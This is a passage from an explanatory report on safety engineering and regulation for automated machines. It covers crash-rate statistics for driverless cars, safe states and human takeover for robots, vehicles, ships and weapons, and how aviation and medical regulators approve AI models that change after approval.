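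An average also combines results from different kinds of road. Waymo opened freeway rides to the public only in November 2025, so freeways can account for only a small part of the 270 million miles. Suppose that 1 percent of a fleet's driving takes place near road works, and that its cars crash there five times as often as human drivers do. If the fleet had 87 percent fewer crashes than human drivers everywhere else, it could still report 82 percent fewer overall, even though road workers would be in more danger.

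The 270 million miles also mix software versions, because Waymo kept changing its software over the several years it took to accumulate them. Suppose that half a million rides a week amount to 2.5 million miles, and that human drivers would have ten injury crashes over that distance. At Waymo's rate there would be about two. If an update doubled the injury-crash rate, the company would see about seven crashes in two weeks instead of the expected three or four, which could still be chance. After four weeks it would see 14 instead of seven and could be fairly sure. A company that releases new software every two weeks would by then have replaced the faulty version, perhaps without correcting the fault.

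Cars with the same software also share its mistakes, and several of Waymo's entered that closure. A crash rate doesn't predict this kind of failure, because a fleet could have an excellent record for years and then every car could misread a new type of road sign on the same morning. The European Commission proposed in October 2026 that manufacturers have an emergency recovery plan for failures across a whole fleet (GlobalAutoRegs).

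Crash figures can also make automated cars look worse than they are. Human drivers often do not report minor collisions, while an automated taxi fleet records nearly all of its own. A car hit from behind while waiting at a red light also counts as "involved in" a crash, whereas the UN requirement concerns collisions that the ADS causes.

On this evidence, taking Waymo's cars off city streets would probably lead to more injuries, because people would make many of the same trips with human drivers. The evidence for freeways is far weaker, and the cars had just failed there in a way that a careful driver would not. California closed the freeways to them but left the city streets open, treating the two as separate ODDs that each need their own evidence.

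## Safe states and human takeover: robots, vehicles, ships and weapons

When a driverless car comes to a road closure it cannot interpret, the obvious response is to stop. In a factory, stopping is nearly always the right response to a fault. If something goes wrong with a saw or a press, the control system cuts the power and the machine comes to rest. Engineers also design machines so that an accidental loss of power stops them. The brakes on a robot arm, for example, usually contain springs that clamp the joints, and an electromagnet holds the springs back only while current flows. A broken wire or a dead power supply therefore stops the arm, just as pressing the emergency stop button does.

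IEC 61508 defines a **safe state** as the state of the equipment once it has achieved safety. A note to the definition adds that some equipment stays safe only while something continuously controls it. The note hardly matters for a press, but it matters a great deal for a machine that balances, drives in traffic or floats:

| Machine | If the power goes off | A safer response | What must keep working |
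|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial robot arm | Brakes clamp the joints | The same | Springs and brake pads |
| Walking robot | It falls | Kneel or sit down, then switch off | Balance control, motors, battery |
| Car in a fast lane | It rolls to a stop in traffic | Pull onto the shoulder or leave the motorway | Sensing, steering, brakes |
| Ship under way | It drifts without steering | Hold position, anchor or make for open water | Propulsion, steering, position sensing |

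Engineers call the arm "fail-safe". The other three have to be "fail-operational", which means that after a failure, enough of the system must still work to bring the machine somewhere safe. This costs more, because the maker needs spare sensors, computers and power supplies. Learned software is also harder to keep out of the safety function, because the safer response often depends on perceiving the surroundings.

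### Robots that fall over

ISO 10218, revised in 2025, covers industrial robot arms and the cells they work in. Machinery engineers distinguish three kinds of stop. A category 0 stop removes power at once, a category 1 stop brings the machine to rest under control, then removes power, and a category 2 stop leaves the power on while the machine stands still. An emergency stop has to be category 0 or 1, so it always ends with the power off.

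ISO 13482 covers service robots outside industry, including robots that people ride or wear. The assumption that a robot is safe once it loses power does not always hold for these robots. For example, a powered exoskeleton that goes limp on a staircase may drop its wearer.

Neither ISO 10218 nor ISO 13482 was written for a two-legged robot in a warehouse. In a proposal for a new standard, BSI explained that the first does not address the risks of a robot moving around, the second does not address industrial settings, and ISO 3691-4, on driverless trucks, excludes robots that balance actively. IEEE (2025) found that most robot standards assume a machine that is fixed in place or stable when it stands still.

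Some arithmetic shows why this is a serious gap. Suppose a humanoid robot is 1.7 metres tall, weighs 70 kilograms and loses power while leaning five degrees. If it topples like a rigid pole, it reaches the floor in a little over a second, and the speed of its head on landing is

√(3 × 9.8 × 1.7) ≈ 7 metres per second

or about 25 kilometres per hour. Pressing the emergency stop because someone is standing too close could therefore cause the injury it was meant to prevent.

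The robot could instead stop walking but keep balancing, or lower itself to the floor before switching off. Either way, balance becomes a safety function that must work continuously. SIL 2 allows up to one dangerous failure per million hours. At that rate, a thousand robots each working 4,000 hours a year would have about four dangerous failures a year in total. Makers also increasingly train walking controllers in simulation, so the balance function may be a learned component, which is difficult to show meets a SIL.

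A maker can avoid much of this by keeping people at least a body length away. But IEEE notes that humanoids are appealing because they promise to work in places designed for people, and fencing them off takes away much of that appeal.

The proposed standard is ISO 25785-1, on industrial mobile robots with "actively controlled stability", which ISO describes as robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. It covers legged robots and wheeled balancing robots in workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, so a humanoid in a shop or a home is outside its scope. It also leaves out robots that people ride, wear or steer continuously. A later Part 2 is to cover integrating robots into particular applications.

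The Institute for Standardization of Serbia's *ISO/WD 25785-1* (2025) lists the text as a working draft in June 2025. ISO has since moved it to a committee draft, which is open for consultation, and DIN says work on a European version began on 9 January 2026. Novanta, a company in the working group, gives a three-year timeline from July 2025 in *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*, which would mean publication in mid-2028. Until then, a manufacturer has to base its safety argument on several standards, none of which covers the whole machine.

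### Where a car should stop

The automotive counterpart of a safe state is the **minimal risk condition**. Its definition became less ambitious during 2020. In January the term meant a state in which the likelihood of a collision "is minimised", according to BSI's *Minimal risk condition* (2020). By June it meant a "stable, stopped condition" that a driver or automated system reaches to reduce the risk of a crash when the vehicle cannot complete its trip.

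Stopping does not always make an automated car safe. Suppose one stops in the fast lane of a motorway, just past a bend, where approaching drivers cannot see it until they are 100 metres away. A driver travelling at 120 kilometres per hour, with the reaction time and braking of the UN's model driver, needs about 112 metres to stop and so hits the car at about 47 kilometres per hour.

UN drafters have also changed their wording. GlobalAutoRegs' *FRAV status report* (2020) records that they preferred "minimal" to "minimum" risk manoeuvre because the manoeuvre depends on road conditions and the best solution available. In May 2026 a proposal replaced "minimal risk manoeuvre" in parts of the draft global rules with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition", alongside a deceleration figure of 4 metres per second squared (GlobalAutoRegs). The record of the amendment doesn't explain the change, but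 one reason is probably that "minimal" suggests no other response would have been less risky, which a manufacturer could hardly prove after a crash, while "mitigated" implies only that the risk was reduced. The new phrase also names a result instead of an action, which suits rules that leave the action to the manufacturer.

The rules state when a vehicle must reach this condition, but not how it must do so or where it must end up. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes a proposal under which the vehicle should be fully stopped with its parking brake on and perhaps its hazard lights on. The examples include stopping in the lane, stopping on the shoulder, leaving the highway and driving to the nearest parking space.

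These end states differ greatly in risk, and the best one depends on what has failed. Suppose a car loses one side camera. Stopping in its lane might carry a 1 in 100 chance of a crash, and crossing to the shoulder with the remaining sensors a 1 in 1,000 chance, so the car should cross. If it has lost all its forward sensors, the chance of a crash while crossing might be 1 in 20, so it should stop where it is. *Minimal Risk Condition for Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems* (2021) argues for this kind of hierarchy, with different conditions for different degradations. BSI's *Minimal risk events (MRX) for automated vehicles* (2025) gives guidance on making the choice, and covers the risk of both the manoeuvre and the stopping place.

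An accident in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 shows the harm a badly chosen safe state can do. A car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, which also hit her and stopped. The Cruise car then tried to pull over while she was underneath it, dragging her about 6 metres at up to 11 kilometres per hour, according to California's motor vehicle department. Pulling over is sensible after most minor collisions, but the car had misjudged what kind of collision this was. Choosing a safe state depends on correct perception as much as driving does.

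Such problems may go unreported under the UN rules. SAE International pointed out in April 2026 that the text does not require a report when a vehicle reaches the mitigated risk condition in an unsafe place or conflicts with other traffic while doing so (GlobalAutoRegs). A manufacturer could therefore report no failures even if its cars regularly stopped on blind bends. The drafters also dropped an explanation of how fallbacks differ between vehicles with and without a person ready to take over, because they had not fully explored the question (GlobalAutoRegs).

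### Ships and the master ashore

A ship keeps moving after its engine is cut. Under the International Maritime Organization's manoeuvring standards, a ship with its engine at full astern should stop within 15 ship lengths, which is 4.5 kilometres for a 300-metre ship. Without power, it takes longer to stop and may not be able to steer. On 26 March 2024, the container ship *Dali* lost electrical power while leaving Baltimore and drifted into the Francis Scott Key Bridge. The bridge collapsed, killing six road workers. People were in command of the *Dali*, but an autonomous ship that shut itself down in the same channel would create the same danger.

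The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, adopted a code for autonomous and remotely operated cargo ships in May 2026. The text, in IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026), uses the term "fallback state" for a predefined state that a ship enters when it can no longer stay within its operational envelope. The envelope describes what the ship can do and under what conditions. If one system fails, such as a camera, but the ship can still operate within its envelope, it is only in a "degraded state". A ship that has left its envelope without reaching a fallback state may be in an "unsafe state". A deviation beyond the fallback state should activate a contingency plan.

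The code does not name a single correct fallback. Dropping anchor may work near a port but not in deep ocean, and holding position may work in open water but block a narrow channel. Designers therefore have to assess the risk of each fallback state and, depending on the result, keep more than one independent state available throughout normal operation. The code also calls for a fallback that does not rely on an operator ashore, in case a security incident cuts communications.

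The code took effect on 1 July 2026 but is not mandatory. IMO expects a mandatory version by 1 July 2030, after governments have gathered experience, and expects it to enter into force on 1 January 2032 (*New international framework will regulate ships*, 2026).

The code keeps the traditional rule that every ship should have a human master who is responsible for its safe operation at all times, however automated the ship is. The master may be in a remote operations centre ashore, but should be on board if anyone else is. Several masters may share a voyage, but only one is responsible at any moment. Each needs enough time to understand the situation before taking over.

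This rule establishes who is in charge, but it doesn't ensure that person can act effectively. Neves da Luz, in *The IMO MASS Code, Flag-State Duties and the Architecture of Control*, calls the danger a "capability gap", in which a master has responsibility without the information, time or means to act on it. The code's design requirements are meant to close this gap. Operators should be able to understand the system's outputs, check its decisions and override it. The override should be simple, immediately available and independent of the system it overrides.

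IMO's expectation that crew and remote operators will always be "able and prepared to take over" autonomous functions without risk to the task is particularly optimistic. People do have more time to take over on a ship than in a car. Two ships six nautical miles apart, heading straight for each other at 15 knots each, have 12 minutes before they meet. But a master who has watched an uneventful screen for hours may need several of those minutes to work out what is happening, and fewer are left if the software reports the problem late.

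### The driver as fallback

Road vehicles leave a human far less time to take over. Under UN rules published on EUR-Lex, only an automated driving system may let the driver disengage from driving. At Level 3, that driver becomes the "fallback user", and the system may ask them to resume driving.

There is a good argument for counting the person who takes over as a protective measure. People can make sense of scenes that no developer thought of, and a driver does not share the gaps in a neural network's training. Safety engineers already count human responses as protection in other settings. ISO 26262 assigns a lower integrity level to a function when drivers can normally control its failure, and process plants commonly count an operator's response to an alarm as a tenfold reduction in risk. If a car requests a takeover once every 1,000 hours and the driver fails to respond properly one time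 in 20, one request goes unhandled every 20,000 hours.

The one-in-20 figure is the weak point. Safety assessments usually credit a plant operator's response only if the operator has at least ten minutes to act, while the UN rule on automated lane keeping normally gives a driver at least ten seconds before the car begins its own stop. At 120 kilometres per hour, a car covers 333 metres in ten seconds.

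Average takeover times look reassuring. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of Take-over Time from Automated Driving*, pooled 129 studies and found a mean of about 2.7 seconds. But a safety case depends on the slowest drivers. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, had 26 people drive a simulator on a motorway, sometimes watching the system and sometimes reading a newspaper, and asked them to take back control when nothing urgent was happening:

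| Before the request | Median time | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Watching the system | 4.6 seconds | 2.0 to 25.8 seconds |
| Reading | 6.1 seconds | 3.2 to 21.0 seconds |

Some of these drivers probably took their time because nothing forced them to hurry, so the longest times exaggerate the delay in an emergency. Other features of such experiments make drivers look better than they are. Participants know someone is watching them, and they may receive several requests in an hour. Zhang and colleagues found that people respond faster after they have experienced a takeover in the same experiment. An owner whose car has driven without trouble for six months has had no such practice.

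Drivers can return their hands to the wheel quickly and still make a bad decision. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor, Tivesten and colleagues had 76 people supervise a highly reliable car on a test track for about 30 minutes. The car then failed to avoid an object in its path, either a stationary dummy car or a large bag. Twenty-one drivers (28 percent) crashed into the object, even though they had their eyes on it and had received instructions about the system's limits. Many had apparently come to expect the car to avoid it.

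That experiment tested supervision rather than responses to a takeover request, so the 28 percent figure is not an estimate of the Level 3 failure rate. It does undermine the idea that watching attentively is enough. It also suggests that people can become worse back-ups as a system becomes more reliable, as Bainbridge argued about industrial operators in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Automation takes away the routine work that keeps people in practice and leaves them the hardest cases.

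Even people whose job is to watch can stop paying attention. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Its sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, which was enough time for an alert driver to brake. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the safety operator had been looking at a phone and looked back at the road only about a second before the crash.

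### Monitoring the driver, or moving the driver elsewhere

Manufacturers can respond to inattention by monitoring the driver. The lane-keeping rule treats a driver as available only if the system has detected at least two signs of availability, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement, in the last 30 seconds. The new UN rules require the system to check that the fallback user is ready before it hands over control. If the user does not respond, the vehicle must reach a mitigated risk condition by itself, according to *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by the security supplier AUTOCRYPT.

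Driver monitoring works well when the driver is asleep, out of the seat or using a phone. It works less well against the problem in Victor and colleagues' experiment, because a camera can detect where drivers are looking but not what they expect to happen.

The requirement that the car stop by itself does more for safety than the monitoring. Suppose there is one takeover request every 1,000 hours and the automatic fallback fails one time in 100. The fallback alone would leave one unhandled failure every 100,000 hours. Adding a driver who fails one time in 20 would reduce that to one every 2 million hours, provided the two fail independently. They may not, because a computer fault could both block the request and disable the fallback, and thick fog could keep both the cameras and the driver from seeing the road. A manufacturer can reasonably count the driver as an extra layer of protection,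 but should show that the car is acceptably safe when nobody responds.

Remote operation replaces the distracted owner with trained staff. It works well when a driverless taxi has stopped and needs advice on getting round a parked lorry, since a delay of some seconds then does little harm. It is too slow for emergency braking, because the video has to reach the operator and the command has to come back before the vehicle brakes.

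Staffing also limits human takeover. Suppose 1,000 cars each need a minute of help every two hours. That makes 500 minutes of work an hour, which ten operators can handle. If a power cut switches off the traffic lights and all the cars ask for help at once, the last one waits 100 minutes. Something like this happened in San Francisco in December 2025, when Waymo cars stopped at junctions during a large power cut. Waymo said that its cars crossed more than 7,000 unlit signals that day, but that a surge of requests to its remote staff caused delays. The IMO code partly addresses this problem at sea. If a centre approved to control one ship adds a second, the authorities may need to review the assumptions behind the approval.

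### Weapons

For a weapon, the nearest thing to a safe state is usually to stop attacking, and military rules rely on human judgement to decide when force is justified. The January 2023 version of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A system that cannot complete an attack within the intended time and area must end it or ask an operator before continuing. If a semi-autonomous weapon loses its communications link, it must not choose new targets by itself. The directive does not require a person to approve every attack, and the word "appropriate" leaves the military much discretion. No international treaty sets a common rule. On 21 November 2026, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules but did not commit to a treaty. Experts have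 two years to draft a text, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Most states favoured a binding agreement, as The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reports, but opposition from the United States and Russia left open whether there will be one (CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026)). The EU AI Act does not cover AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

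## Changing a model after approval: aircraft and medical devices

A machine's approval covers the design that the authority examined. Process plant operators reopen the hazard analysis when someone changes a pressure limit, and UN rules require carmakers to return to the approval authority when a software update affects an approved property. These arrangements suit occasional, deliberate changes. But developers may retrain a learned component every few weeks, and some components can keep learning without anyone deciding on each change. Aviation authorities have so far concentrated on fixed models, while the US medical device regulator lets manufacturers agree some future changes with it in advance.

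### Three ways to manage a model

A trained model is a calculation with adjustable parameters, written together here as θ. After approval, there are three possibilities:

- A **frozen model** keeps the same θ for as long as it is in use.
- A **model updated in planned releases** has a series of versions, θ₁, θ₂ and so on. Each version stays fixed while in use, and the maker tests the next one before it replaces the last.
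- A **continually learning model** changes its own parameters in use. After each new batch of data it computes θₙ₊₁ = U(θₙ, data), where U is an update rule, and starts using the result without anyone testing it first.

A device that installs a new version overnight is not continually learning if the maker tested that version beforehand.

Approving a fixed design works only for a frozen model, because test results apply to one set of parameters. Each planned release needs its own tests or a good reason for relying on the old ones. A continually learning model changes during testing. If the test takes 3,000 cases and the model updates after every 100, it will have changed about 30 times by the end, so the result doesn't apply to any model in use.

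Freezing has a cost too, because a fixed model can get worse at its job when conditions change. Suppose a camera system finds runways for pilots while airports are replacing their old lamps with LEDs, which look different to the camera. The model misses the runway on one approach in 2,000 with old lamps and one in 200 with LEDs. If a share *s* of approaches are to runways with LEDs, its overall miss rate is

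0.0005(1 − *s*) + 0.005*s*

At approval, with LEDs on 2 percent of approaches, the model's miss rate is about 0.0006, below a limit of 0.001. Without any change to the aircraft, the rate exceeds the limit once the LED share reaches 11 percent, and it is nearly 0.002 at 30 percent.

### Who has authority in the cockpit

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sorts AI applications by how authority is divided between the software and a person. EASA set out Levels 1A to 3B in the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024. Level 0 appears in a paper that EASA (2026) presented to Asia-Pacific regulators. Applied to software that finds runways, the levels might look like this:

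| Level | Division of authority | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Software analyses information with no link to a decision | Sorts recorded approaches by weather after the flight |
| 1A | Software adds to what a person perceives | Outlines the runway on the pilot's display |
| 1B | Software helps a person choose | Suggests abandoning the landing |
| 2A | Software cooperates and can act, under a person's oversight | Steers towards the runway the pilot selected |
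| 2B | Software and person collaborate, with the person able to override | Works out a new approach with the pilot and flies part of it |
| 3A | Software decides and acts, with a person as safeguard | Lands a drone while a remote supervisor watches |
| 3B | Software decides and acts unsupervised | Lands a drone with nobody watching |

Developers are still working mostly at the lower end. One of the ten finalists in EASA's September 2026 contest is a cockpit assistant that organises information and compares options for the crew. Its maker, Kairós Aeroespacial, insists that the pilot still makes the decisions (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*).

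The levels do not indicate whether a model may change. A drone at Level 3B can have a frozen model, and a display at Level 1A could in principle learn on every flight.

EASA also limits how serious the consequences of a failure may be. On aviation's scale from level E to level A, the strictest, EASA will initially accept supervised learning, in which developers train a model on labelled examples, only up to level C. It will accept unsupervised learning, which looks for patterns in unlabelled data, only at level D. A runway outline could qualify if the worst result of an error were more work for the pilot and a smaller safety margin, but a system that lands an airliner in fog could not.

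Designers of conventional aircraft systems can sometimes give a part a lower assurance level when an independent part would catch its errors. EASA does not allow this for parts inside an "AI/ML constituent", its term for a model together with the software that prepares its inputs and processes its outputs.

This caution is easier to defend in aviation than on the roads because there is less room for improvement. The National Academies committee cites a 2022 fatality risk for commercial jets of 0.11 per million flights. At that rate, a person could fly every day for about 25,000 years, on average, before being in a fatal accident. Replacing proven equipment with a learned component could easily make that record worse.

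### The W-shaped process

*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) attributes the shortcomings of aviation standards such as DO-178C to the fact that AI development now starts from data instead of requirements. EASA's response is **learning assurance**, planned work to show, with enough confidence, that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process. The work must also show that the model performs as required, handles data it has not seen before, and is robust.

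EASA draws the process as a W, in effect two V-models side by side. The first V produces a trained model, and the second converts that model into a form that can run on an aircraft.

For the runway detector, the first V starts with the requirements and the operating conditions, which include distance, weather, light and camera properties such as blur from vibration. Developers then specify the data. They must be able to trace where the images came from, show that nobody has corrupted them, and explain why they represent the airports where the aircraft will land. As in AMLAS, they keep separate sets of images for training, choosing between candidate models and the final test. On the upward stroke of the first V, they verify the trained model against its requirements.

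In the second V, engineers convert the model to run on the aircraft's computer, test it again there, integrate it with the other systems and verify the result.

Changing the model means repeating steps from both Vs. To handle LED lamps, developers would collect new images, retrain the network, check that it still recognises the old lamps, and repeat the conversion and tests. EASA encourages automated tools for building and testing models, and checks of recorded flight data for drift. It also wants strict version control, so that "only tested and approved models are deployed". This arrangement works for planned releases but not for continual learning.

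Under European aviation law, an approved design organisation can approve minor changes to an aircraft itself, while major changes generally need approval from EASA. A change is major if it appreciably affects airworthiness. An engineer can often judge this for a new bracket or a corrected line of code by checking which parts or functions it affects, but may not know whether retraining a neural network has such an effect until after the tests.

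### A collision-avoidance table that a computer can recheck

Some learned components are much easier to recheck after a change. ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones, chooses between five pieces of advice: no action, a weak or strong left turn, and a weak or strong right turn. Its developers used an optimisation program to score each piece of advice in a very large number of encounters. The resulting table took up more than 2 gigabytes, a lot for an aircraft computer, so researchers trained 45 small neural networks to approximate it.

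Unlike a pedestrian detector, these networks have a nearly complete specification, because engineers can compare their outputs with the table. For inputs between the table's entries, engineers can use mathematical proof. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved several properties of the networks, such as how they respond to a distant, slow aircraft. It also found an input that violated one of the properties it checked, even though the networks were small.

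If developers retrain such a network, a computer can repeat the comparisons and proofs without new flight data, so planned releases take fairly little work. These checks do not protect against every kind of drift, because the optimisation relied on assumptions about how aircraft move. If a new kind of drone turns much faster than the developers assumed, the network may match the table perfectly and still give bad advice.

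### Aviation rules in draft

EASA published its first rulemaking proposal on AI, Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, in November 2025. It responds to the EU AI Act, whose requirements apply to aircraft indirectly, through aviation law. According to Unmanned Airspace, the proposal covers AI Levels 1 and 2 and both supervised and unsupervised learning, and leaves reinforcement learning and generative AI for later. Comments closed in March 2026, and by September EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal is planned to adapt the general rules to particular fields. The rulemaking task's terms of reference list regulations that EASA may amend, including those on aircrew, air traffic controllers and aerodromes.

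In June 2026 EASA (2026) also published a draft third issue of its concept paper, which adds Level 3 and reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model learns by trial and error from rewards, as when a drone practises landings in a simulator. This training can end before approval, so the model can still be frozen.

Manufacturers also need an agreed way to show compliance. SAE International and EUROCAE have been writing a joint standard for this, ARP6983/ED-324, since 2019. The first edition focuses on models that developers train before installation and then leave fixed. A draft released for comment in summer 2025 drew extensive responses, according to EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), which gave a publication target of the third quarter of 2026. The standard missed that date, and EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists it as a draft, now due on 31 December 2026. A study of what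 reinforcement learning would require is due in June 2027. EASA's proposal already refers to the draft standard, although neither document is final.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* in July 2024. The roadmap separates "learned" AI, which is fixed before use, from "learning" AI, which changes during operation. For learned AI, the FAA expects to adapt existing methods of assuring a design, and a retrained model counts as a new version. Learning AI would need assurance that continues throughout operation, and the FAA has no established method for that. The roadmap guides the agency's work and imposes no requirements on manufacturers.

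| Document | Learning it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, second issue | Supervised to level C, unsupervised at level D | Guidance since March 2024 |
| EASA concept paper, draft third issue | Adds reinforcement learning | Comments closed in August 2026 |
| EASA rulemaking proposal | Supervised and unsupervised | Awaiting responses to comments in September 2026 |
| ARP6983/ED-324 | Training before installation | Draft, due on 31 December 2026 |
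| FAA roadmap | Learned AI first, learning AI as a separate problem | Published in July 2024, not binding |

### Approving a change before it exists

Conditions change faster for medical software than for aircraft. Hospitals buy new scanners, laboratories change their tests, and the mix of patients shifts. In the United States, the maker of an authorised device normally needs a new submission to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. In December 2022 Congress confirmed an alternative, the **predetermined change control plan**. The maker describes future changes in its original application, and if the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without applying again.

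The FDA had already authorised such a plan in February 2020, for software that guides users through a heart ultrasound. Its final guidance on plans for AI, issued in December 2024, asks for three parts. Suppose a company sells software that flags bleeding in the brain on CT scans:

| Part of the plan | What the company might write |
|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Retrain on scans from more hospitals, and extend the software to a second brand of scanner |
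| Modification protocol | How to collect and label scans, retrain the model, test it, release it and inform users |
| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of each change, alone and together, and how the tests control the risks |

The changes must stay within the device's intended use. The company could not use this plan to start detecting tumours.

The company must set the protocol's acceptance thresholds before it has a new model. The approved version finds 90 percent of bleeds (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 90 percent of scans without one (its specificity). The company commits to releasing a new version only if the lower end of the 95 percent confidence interval is at least 87 percent for both measures and measured sensitivity is at least 87 percent on each brand of scanner.

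The retrained model finds 372 of 400 bleeds, or 93 percent, with an interval from about 90.5 to 95.5 percent. It correctly clears 900 of 1,000 other scans, or 90 percent, with an interval whose lower end is about 88 percent. Both results pass, but only 50 of the bleeds came from the second brand of scanner, and the model found 41 of those, or 82 percent. So the company cannot release this version under the plan, even though it is better overall.

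Fifty scans are too few for the last test to be reliable. A model that really finds 90 percent of bleeds on the new scanner would fail it nearly a quarter of the time, while one that finds only 82 percent would pass nearly one time in five. An FDA reviewer must therefore check the number of scans in each group as well as the thresholds.

The comparison also needs a fixed baseline. If the plan let each version be one percentage point worse than the last, ten releases could take sensitivity from 90 to 80 percent without violating it. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2021) call this gradual loss "bio-creep" in *Approval policies for modifications to machine learning-based software as a medical device*. In their simulations, approval policies were prone to bio-creep unless they controlled the error rate over the whole series of updates. Controlling it reduced the problem and still let through most useful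 changes.

An inadequate model can also pass by luck if a company tests many candidate models on the same scans. If each inadequate model has a 5 percent chance of passing, the chance that at least one of 20 passes could be as high as 64 percent. A good protocol limits the number of attempts or requires new test scans.

### Other countries

| Place | How it treats changes |
|---|---|
| European Union | An independent assessment body reviews substantial changes to most AI devices. Under the AI Act, changes that the maker planned at the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications |
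| Britain | The regulator, the MHRA, agreed five guiding principles for change plans with the FDA and Health Canada in 2023 |
| Japan | Since September 2020, makers have been able to have a change plan confirmed, then notify the authorities of each planned change without applying for a new approval |
| China | Under a 2022 review guideline, retraining on new data requires a change of registration if it significantly alters the model's measured performance |

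Japan's system is closest to the American one. China's test depends on the size of a change's effect, so a maker has to apply again whether its new model is much better or much worse. This protects against surprises but delays large improvements the most.

### What the public can learn about the evidence

By mid-2025, the FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices had more than 1,200 entries. It gave each device's maker, date and medical specialty but not whether it had a change plan, so anyone counting the plans had to search the individual approval summaries.

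Those summaries often leave out basic facts. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) examined 691 devices cleared up to 2023. The summaries gave no study design for 47 percent of them, no training sample size for 53 percent and no demographic information for 96 percent. Only six devices had data from a randomised trial. *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (Muralidharan, Adewale and colleagues, 2024), which covered nearly the same set of devices, found that 3.6 percent of the summaries reported patients' race or ethnicity and 9 percent included a prospective study of the device after its release.

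The FDA sees more than it publishes, so a company may have supplied a figure that is missing from the summary. But a hospital that reads only the summary often cannot tell whether the original tests included patients like its own. It would have even more trouble judging whether a later version, released under a plan, still suited those patients.

### The case for and against pre-approved change

Supporters of change plans argue that requiring a new review for each version keeps known faults in use. In the CT example, suppose 20,000 patients with bleeds are scanned each year. Raising sensitivity from 90 to 93 percent would find 50 more bleeds a month. If a new review took five months, the old version would miss 250 bleeds that the new one would have found.

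Supporters of a new review can reply that some updates will be harmful and that a company is a poor judge of its own product. Suppose a bad update makes the software miss 50 more bleeds a month, and a regulator's review would have caught the problem. If the company takes five months to notice it, the plan does more good than harm as long as fewer than half of the updates are bad. If the company takes two years, the limit falls to about one in six. The case for pre-approved change depends heavily on how quickly someone would notice a bad update.

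In *Algorithms on regulatory lockdown in medicine*, Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2019) argued that regulators should put less effort into planning for future changes and more into monitoring risk continuously. Their argument applies to frozen models too, because they can still become less safe.

The evidence on drift supports monitoring, but it does not show that all models decay quickly. For *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury* (2017), Davis, Lasko and colleagues built models from one year of American veterans' hospital records and tested them on the following nine years. The models stayed about as good at ranking patients by risk, but they increasingly overestimated that risk, which matters if doctors treat everyone above a fixed risk level.

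Drift can also be sudden. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) report in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* that the University of Michigan's hospital switched off a widely used sepsis alert in April 2020 because the pandemic had changed its patients and the software was producing spurious alerts. A plan to retrain the model every six months would have been too slow, but staff were able to switch it off in time.

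Monitoring that tracks only overall accuracy can miss changes in the data a model receives. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues studied chest X-rays from before and during the COVID-19 pandemic and found that the model's overall performance stayed steady although the images had clearly changed (*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, 2024). They also found that detecting drift depends heavily on the number of images, so a small hospital may notice a problem much later than a large one.

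Retraining can make a model less accurate. When a model works, doctors act on its warnings and prevent some of the predicted harm. The new records then make the patients they helped look as if they had been at low risk, and a model retrained on those records learns to underestimate the risk for similar patients. Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2023) simulated this with intensive-care records in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care Settings*. After a single retraining, with sensitivity held at 90 percent, their models lost between 9 and 39 percent of their specificity.

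Most of this research concerns hospital prediction models and simulations, and much less concerns authorised devices in everyday use. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Patel and colleagues, 2025) found 182 recalls among 950 devices, about 43 percent of them within a year of authorisation. Recalls that early point more to weak testing before release than to drift caused by slow changes in patients.

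On balance, pre-approval is reasonable for narrow changes, such as support for a new scanner, when the company tests the updated device on fresh data, compares it with the original version and can quickly withdraw a bad release. Pre-approval is hard to justify when nobody checks the device's results against patients' later outcomes, because a bad update could then remain in use for years.

### Where a model may learn in use

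Functional safety guidance allows learning in service only for components that cannot affect a safety function. Medical regulators are slightly more permissive. The FDA's guidance allows a change plan to include updates that the software makes automatically and updates that differ between hospitals or patients. The company has to specify the limits and tests in advance, which is difficult before the data arrive. The EU AI Act also provides for high-risk systems that continue to learn, and requires their makers to guard against feedback loops like the one Vaid and colleagues simulated. China's 2022 guideline is stricter, and makers must switch self-learning off or confine it to training and research so that its results do not reach patients.

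Learning during use can be manageable when a device adjusts itself to one patient. The Omnipod 5 insulin pump, which the FDA cleared in January 2022, updates its estimate of the wearer's insulin needs at each change of the disposable pod, about every three days. Because the update rule is fixed and the estimate is a single quantity, engineers can test the pump across the whole range of values the estimate might reach. They could not do this for an image network that was free to change millions of parameters.

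## The EU's "safety component" and its harmonised standards

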